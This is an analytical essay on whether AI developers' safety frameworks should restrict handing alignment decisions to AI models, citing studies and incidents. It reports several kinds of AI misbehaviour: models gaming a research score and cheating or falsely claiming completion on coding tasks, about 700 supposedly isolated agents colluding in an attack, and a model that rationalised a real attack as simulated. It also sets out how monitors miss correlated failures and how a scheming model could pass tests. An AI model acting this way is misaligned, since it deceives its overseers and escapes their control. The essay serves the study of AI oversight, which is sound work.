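A letter from the office of US Representative Casar criticises Anthropic for starting its review so late. One incident from April went undetected for about three months, and the review began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair, because even a very good search tool can't find incidents until someone decides to use it.

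The letter also describes a failure of judgment by Claude Mythos 5, which correctly worked out that its next step would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The mistake is understandable because the model's instructions described the environment as a simulation. But it is a reason to be cautious about using models as judges, because a model can reach the right answer and then abandon it.

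Another search was for misuse. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons weren't running on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of their alarms. Once Anthropic found out, it had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything people had written in about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

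So people read 92 transcripts and relied on a model's judgment for nearly all the rest. This was probably still a good use of their time. If 1,000 of the exchanges had been dangerous, someone who read 10,000 at random would have had only about a 7 percent chance of seeing one. But the only mistakes staff can find by reading the flagged transcripts are false alarms. To estimate how many dangerous exchanges Sonnet 5 missed, they would need to test it on examples they already knew were dangerous.

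According to The Next Web, Anthropic concluded from the episode that it was more likely to have other, similar problems it didn't know about. A failed automated check is generally harder to notice than an absent human reviewer, because a filter that isn't running can look the same as one that has found nothing.

### Claude as an alignment researcher

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude did alignment research with very little direction. Claude worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. This stands in for a problem people may face later, when they have to supervise models smarter than themselves.

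The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered". It is 0 if the strong model ends up only as good as its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it can. For example, if the teacher scores 60 percent on a test and the strong model is capable of 80, reaching 75 recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising existing methods and recovered 0.23. Anthropic then gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run code, a shared forum, storage, and a server that scored their ideas. Each copy also got a different, deliberately vague starting point, because copies without one quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Giving the copies a detailed workflow also reduced progress. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a total cost of about $18,000, the copies had recovered 0.97.

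These methods were less successful elsewhere. The best one recovered 0.94 on maths tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks that the copies hadn't seen. The second-best recovered 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 using its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea this way, with a simple scoring method, so a better trial might still find a benefit.

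Some of the copies also tried to game the score. In one case, Claude found a shortcut that let the strong model do well at maths without learning anything from its teacher. The researchers noticed and disqualified these entries. They had also chosen the problem and the measure themselves, so they clearly weren't deferring to Claude.

This was easier because the problem had a single objective score, which is why Anthropic chose it. Most alignment problems don't have one. Anthropic suggests that evaluation could become the bottleneck in alignment research, because models can produce ideas much faster than people can check whether the experiments are sound. The obvious fix is to let models do the evaluation too, and then they would be judging alignment as well as researching it.

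A later experiment came closer to this. Anthropic had Claude train models, without human help, to do better on public benchmarks for alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude found fixes for all ten categories of failure without making the models less capable, according to a summary in Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. But Claude only had to improve the scores, and a model could get a perfect score on a benchmark that contains only obvious lies while still telling subtle ones.

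### How reliable are models as judges?

METR measured monitoring more directly in a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published in May. Monitors caught more than 80 percent of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's findings. METR also looked at 44 documented incidents of misalignment, and found that 16 percent of agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. It concluded that agents in February and March could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment (AI running without the company's permission), but not a very robust one.

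A catch rate of 80 percent is good if a model has to misbehave many times to do serious damage and each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. The chance that five attempts in a row go unnoticed is then about 0.03 percent. But a model that has got past a monitor once can probably do so again in the same way, so the real chance could be much closer to 20 percent.

Real monitoring may also be worse than the artificial scenarios suggest. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR's October reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's May assessment also excluded indirect ways of undermining human control. These presumably include a model quietly skewing safety research, which would be especially dangerous if other models relied on the results.

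*Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports Anthropic's warning that models may understand how the company tests and monitors them better than its researchers believe. If so, a model used to judge safety might grade honestly only when it suspects that people are checking its grades.

One remedy is to have a second model check the first, but this works best if the two fail independently, and the July break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that they will. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have focused mainly on how their evaluation was scored.

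Those agents were working on tasks, not monitoring other agents. A model whose only job is to find misbehaviour has less reason to take part in it, so monitors may well be more reliable than this incident suggests.

People's opinions aren't fully independent of the model's either. In Anthropic's randomised trial *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. When the analysts had to make a judgment call, the agent favoured an option the researchers had randomly assigned to it, and the analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. Because the assignment was random, the quality of the option alone can't explain why they agreed so often.

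The analysts weren't necessarily careless, since such choices often have several reasonable answers, and someone with no preference might as well accept a suggestion. They might have resisted a clearly wrong one. But whether a model is safe enough to use is often ambiguous too, so a person who approves a model's recommendation may be adding less of their own judgment than it seems.

### When a mediocre check beats a rare one

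Still, models are often the best available checkers because they can check everything. Suppose a company has a million transcripts, 100 of which contain sabotage, and its staff have time to read 1,000. If they choose at random, they have about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one case. A model that reads every transcript and catches 30 percent of the sabotage would find 30 cases. Even if it raised 20 false alarms for each real case it found, staff would have only 630 transcripts to read. The company would be much safer with the model, even if a person would judge any single transcript better.

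If the monitor shares the agents' fault and clears all 100 cases of sabotage, staff would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen cleared transcripts to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. It would take much less work to plant 20 known cases and see how many the monitor flags, or to use a monitor from another developer. Planting cases works only if the monitor can't tell them from real ones, so it gets harder as models get better at recognising tests.

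The argument for low-effort checking also depends on there being far too much for people to read. There are too many transcripts, but a company makes perhaps a few dozen decisions a year about whether a new model is safe to use for research or whether the monitors themselves are good enough. People have time to look at the evidence for each decision themselves, and a mistake could affect every later model.

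## What would an explicit rule for deference contain, and does it belong in these frameworks?

Before letting a model settle questions about alignment, a company would have to show that the model can answer them well enough and is honestly trying to do so. Researchers have proposed ways to test both, but they disagree about how well the tests would work where nobody can check the answers. The frameworks could already name the alignment decisions that people must make on independent evidence. Criteria for handing those decisions to a model would be much harder to write, and could do harm if companies wrote them too early.

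### What a company would have to show

One proposal from 2025 has the company assess the model like a job candidate, by comparing it with the people it would replace, because human overseers also leak secrets, make mistakes and stop paying attention after too many false alarms. The company may hand over a task if the model is more trustworthy than those people and more capable in every way that matters for the task.

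The tests of competence resemble hiring. Experts interview the model about hard problems, and staff notice how often they take its suggestions. To find out what a model can do over longer periods, the company could train one on data that leaves out all safety research from 2024, then see whether it makes the same discoveries. This would be expensive, so a company could probably do it only a few times.

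Under this proposal, a model is trustworthy if its behaviour in tests is a good guide to how safely it will do the job. The company could argue that the model isn't faking good behaviour and that the job resembles the tests. It could also argue that AIs watching each other would expose any that misbehaved, or that the models have incentives to behave well, such as payment for catching each other's misalignment. Finally, it could argue that AIs under human supervision have already studied the question so thoroughly that more supervised work wouldn't change the answer. People would check this by raising objections and reading the parts of the logs that address them.

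Critics objected that if people can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones, training a model on their approval will only teach it to be convincing. Defenders replied that a model could learn how careful people change their minds in response to evidence, then do far more of that reasoning than any person has time for. But that works only if the model isn't faking, and the critics doubt developers could fix a model that was. Training it until a test no longer detects deception might make it better at deceiving.

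In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith aims for a milestone short of full deference. AI reaches it when it can safely do every kind of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, even if people still need to check its work.

Carlsmith distinguishes evidence about a piece of work from evidence about whoever produced it. A manager who reviews an employee's code might catch most honest mistakes but miss a bug the employee hid on purpose, so the review is enough only if the manager also has reason to think the employee isn't hiding bugs. People usually have such reasons to trust a colleague, but they have to look for reasons to trust a model. They could study its internal workings, or how its behaviour carries over from easy tasks to harder ones. For example, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems, test whether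 it stays reliable on harder ones they can still mark, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems they can't. A scheming model, which secretly pursues its own goals, could defeat this method by behaving well on everything people can mark.

Redwood Research asks for a model with good judgment as well as honesty and technical skill. The model would have to foresee safety problems, make sensible strategic decisions with little feedback, and stay reliable through the equivalent of decades of human work. A reasonable target is to match a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. The model wouldn't have to be perfect, because a good enough one would work on making its successors better aligned and wiser.

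Redwood suggests several tests:

- Have the model work in a field such as string theory, with recent results withheld from its training, so that experts can compare its progress with what people found.
- Ask it to reproduce safety research that organisations did but never published.
- Give it easy opportunities to cheat.
- Run a trial that lasts a fifth as long as the planned period of deference.
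- Deliberately weaken supervision during training and measure how much worse the model behaves. If slightly weaker supervision makes it much worse, it probably can't be trusted with work that nobody can supervise.

These tests would mean little if the model were scheming, so Redwood assumes developers have ruled that out separately. Even then, it doesn't expect the tests to provide high assurance, and it thinks they would probably be "a huge mess" if a company had to do everything in a few months.

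Redwood is more optimistic about what happens after a good start, and guesses that the AIs would then have perhaps a 90 percent chance or better of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over rivals. But a rule for deference would have to define a good start, and Redwood admits that nobody really knows what counts as one.

### Why checkable research is easier to hand over

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. An example of a crisp task is proving a theorem, while a fuzzy one is deciding what an experiment implies about a model's alignment. For crisp tasks, a company can train the model on correct answers and reject bad work whatever the model's motives, so it needs to trust the model much less.

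In the paper, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Judging alignment is one of these, because nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and decide how much these reveal. In most sciences, later work eventually corrects bad judgments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments forced them to give up the idea. But a catastrophe might be the first clear sign that a company was wrong about a model's alignment.

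Combining evidence is also difficult. If three tests each have a 10 percent chance of passing a misaligned model, and they fail independently, the chance that it passes all three is only 0.1 percent. If all three fail for the same reason, such as that the model can tell when it is being tested, the chance is 10 percent. A safety case that wrongly assumed independence could therefore understate the risk by a factor of 100, even if it described each test accurately.

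People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect a model's mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards a model for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Some are also unlike human errors. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the name and work out the test's purpose. Less subtle failures are also common. Among older models given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples.

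Carlsmith is more hopeful, because a lot of alignment research is experimental, and people have a good record of judging experimental science. They are worse at judging research that relies only on thought and argument, such as philosophy or an overall safety strategy. Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to improve how people judge the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them.

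Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. They point out that even routine experiments require judgment, such as deciding which kinds of misbehaviour to look for, and that current methods of AI-assisted oversight have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share sources of error. The disagreement is largely about whether methods that work when people know the answer will also work when they don't.

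Experiments like the one in which Claude fixed ten kinds of alignment failure haven't settled this. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that its results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and it didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

A rule that reflected this difference might let a model decide whether a software bug caused a strange test result, since staff can fix the bug and rerun the test. People would still decide whether the tests were good enough to justify using a new model.

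### Five generations that check each other

In most plans for deference, each model helps to judge the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company builds five generations of models and each has a 2 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. The chance that at least one is flawed is 9.6 percent (1 − 0.98⁵).

Now suppose each model's predecessor examines it and independently catches 80 percent of serious flaws, which the company then fixes. The chance that a given generation has an undetected flaw falls to 0.4 percent, and the chance that at least one of the five has one falls to about 2 percent (1 − 0.996⁵). This is a large improvement, and it requires very little human work.

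But the checks miss any flaw that the predecessor shares with its successor and does not treat as a flaw. The chance returns to 9.6 percent if every flaw is of this kind, and is about 5.9 percent if half are.

The risk is higher if each model passes its flaws on to the next. If the checks catch nothing, the fifth model has a 2 percent chance of being flawed when models don't inherit flaws, and a 9.6 percent chance when they always do, because it then carries any flaw introduced in the five generations. The risk therefore builds up in the newest model, which is probably also the most capable.

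If the company's checks found no flaws in five generations, that would be very weak evidence that the checks work. Checks that couldn't detect any flaws would give the same result, and because flaws are rare, even checks that caught 80 percent of them would have about a 92 percent chance of finding nothing in that time.

The job-candidate proposal deals with this by requiring that the models' failures be no more correlated with each other than with human failures. Otherwise, replacing people with models removes someone who might have noticed what all the models missed. A company could train its examiners on different data to make their failures less alike. Planting flaws would help less, because people can plant only the kinds they know how to create.

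### What it costs never to defer

The simplest rule would forbid deference permanently. This would avoid the problem of shared flaws between models, but people are slow and there aren't many experts in alignment. Carlsmith worries that AI will greatly accelerate work on making models more capable while safety research still has to wait for people. Suppose a company is three months ahead of a careless rival, and making the next models safe would take people 25 years. To finish in time, the company would have to work 100 times as fast as people could alone.

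A ban could also fail in practice. If agents completed 10,000 tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours, redoing the work would take 5,000 people working eight-hour days. Checking is usually quicker than redoing, but if a company didn't have enough reviewers, people would probably approve work they hadn't checked. The company would then be deferring to its models despite the ban.

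Redwood thinks that if a company is in a great hurry and can't buy more time, its best option is probably to defer to AIs only slightly above the minimum necessary ability. Redwood prefers these weaker models because they are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming, but it still considers deferring in a rush hugely risky and would much prefer more time. In the meantime, a company could defer to AIs on some tasks and leave others, such as strategic decisions, to people.

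Some objections to deference would apply even to a perfectly trustworthy model, since people might lose their say over decisions that affect them. Forethought, a research organisation, responds that on several plausible views, the quality of decisions matters more than democratic input. This is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's position on fully autonomous self-improvement. The dispute matters less for a narrow rule about which tests a model may grade than for a rule that lets models run the whole research programme.

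### Proposals to slow automated research

How much a company loses by refusing to defer depends heavily on how much time it has. In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

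The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this let people sign even if they weren't sure a slowdown would ever be necessary. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. Both companies publicly supported the idea. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, who wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for a slowdown voluntarily before the government got involved.

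The letter left open what pacing would involve. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) proposed a more specific version in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Progress. The government and companies would work out which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move researchers and computing power to other work, such as making existing AI more widely useful, making further automation safer, or helping society withstand the effects of new capabilities.

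The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to draft guidelines in advance with input from companies and outside experts. The guidelines would include risk thresholds and the levels of human oversight required for automated research. They could also include a rule about deference. If every company followed it, none would lose ground to the others by keeping people involved.

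However, the Institute doesn't propose numbers for the thresholds or ask companies to commit to the guidelines. It also writes that "paced" research might still make AI improve much faster than it does today, so people might struggle to keep up. And moving resources into safety research would give people even more research to judge.

International pacing would also require ways to verify that other countries were complying, and the Institute considers these underdeveloped. A company can't count on any of this being ready in time, so it still needs its own rule.

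### Should the rule go in the frameworks?

The best argument for putting a rule in the frameworks is that their thresholds mark roughly when companies will need one. Near that point, models may produce more safety evidence than people can check, and the company has to reconsider its safeguards anyway. Anthropic has already told investors that it has met its threshold. Redwood also worries that companies will put off preparing to defer, because it sounds frightening, while still building more powerful models. A rule tied to a threshold would make it harder to delay that preparation.

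A written rule would also make deference easier to audit. At present, an outside reviewer who suspected that an executive simply accepted a model's verdict would have trouble showing that this broke any rule. If the framework required the executive to examine evidence that no model had selected or graded, the reviewer could ask to see that evidence without having to prove that the decision was wrong.

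One objection is that capability and trust require different evidence. Benchmarks and measurements of progress can show a company how much AI speeds up its research, but they reveal little about whether a model would judge its successor's alignment honestly and sensibly. The company therefore has good reason not to treat crossing a threshold as a sign that a model deserves trust. But the threshold could still determine when the company must follow a rule about trust, as it already does for other safeguards.

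A more serious objection is that a bad criterion could encourage deference. Suppose a framework let a model approve its successors once it had caught 95 percent of planted flaws. A company could meet this standard, stop checking and truthfully say it had followed its policy, even if the model missed every flaw that people hadn't thought to plant. Without the criterion, the executive who approved the successor might at least feel responsible for looking further. Researchers don't yet know what evidence would be enough, so any pass mark companies chose now would be mostly a guess, and competition would give them a reason to choose an easy one.

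This objection doesn't apply to a rule that only restricts deference. A company can reserve certain decisions for people before it knows when a model would deserve trust.

A framework that relies on safety cases would still need to require some evidence that doesn't depend on models. Google DeepMind requires safety cases, and a good one would explain why its evidence was believable, including any evidence produced by models. But Bowkis and colleagues mainly fear a convincing safety case that is badly wrong, and models might help to write it. Anthropic and OpenAI would need to put the rule somewhere else, since their frameworks don't generally require safety cases.

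The frameworks should probably include a short restriction now and leave the criteria for lifting it until the science is better. For example, a company could require a named person to approve each new generation of models for use in research, based partly on evidence not selected or graded by any model. Major changes to the tests or monitors could require the same approval. The company would have to publish and explain any exceptions.

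Such a rule would still let models run experiments, recommend decisions and clear routine work. It would slow the company only on the few decisions that affect everything its models do afterwards. The main difficulty would be keeping some of the evidence independent as models took over more of the research. The company would have to keep enough people who could design a test and read the results themselves, even when a model could do both faster.
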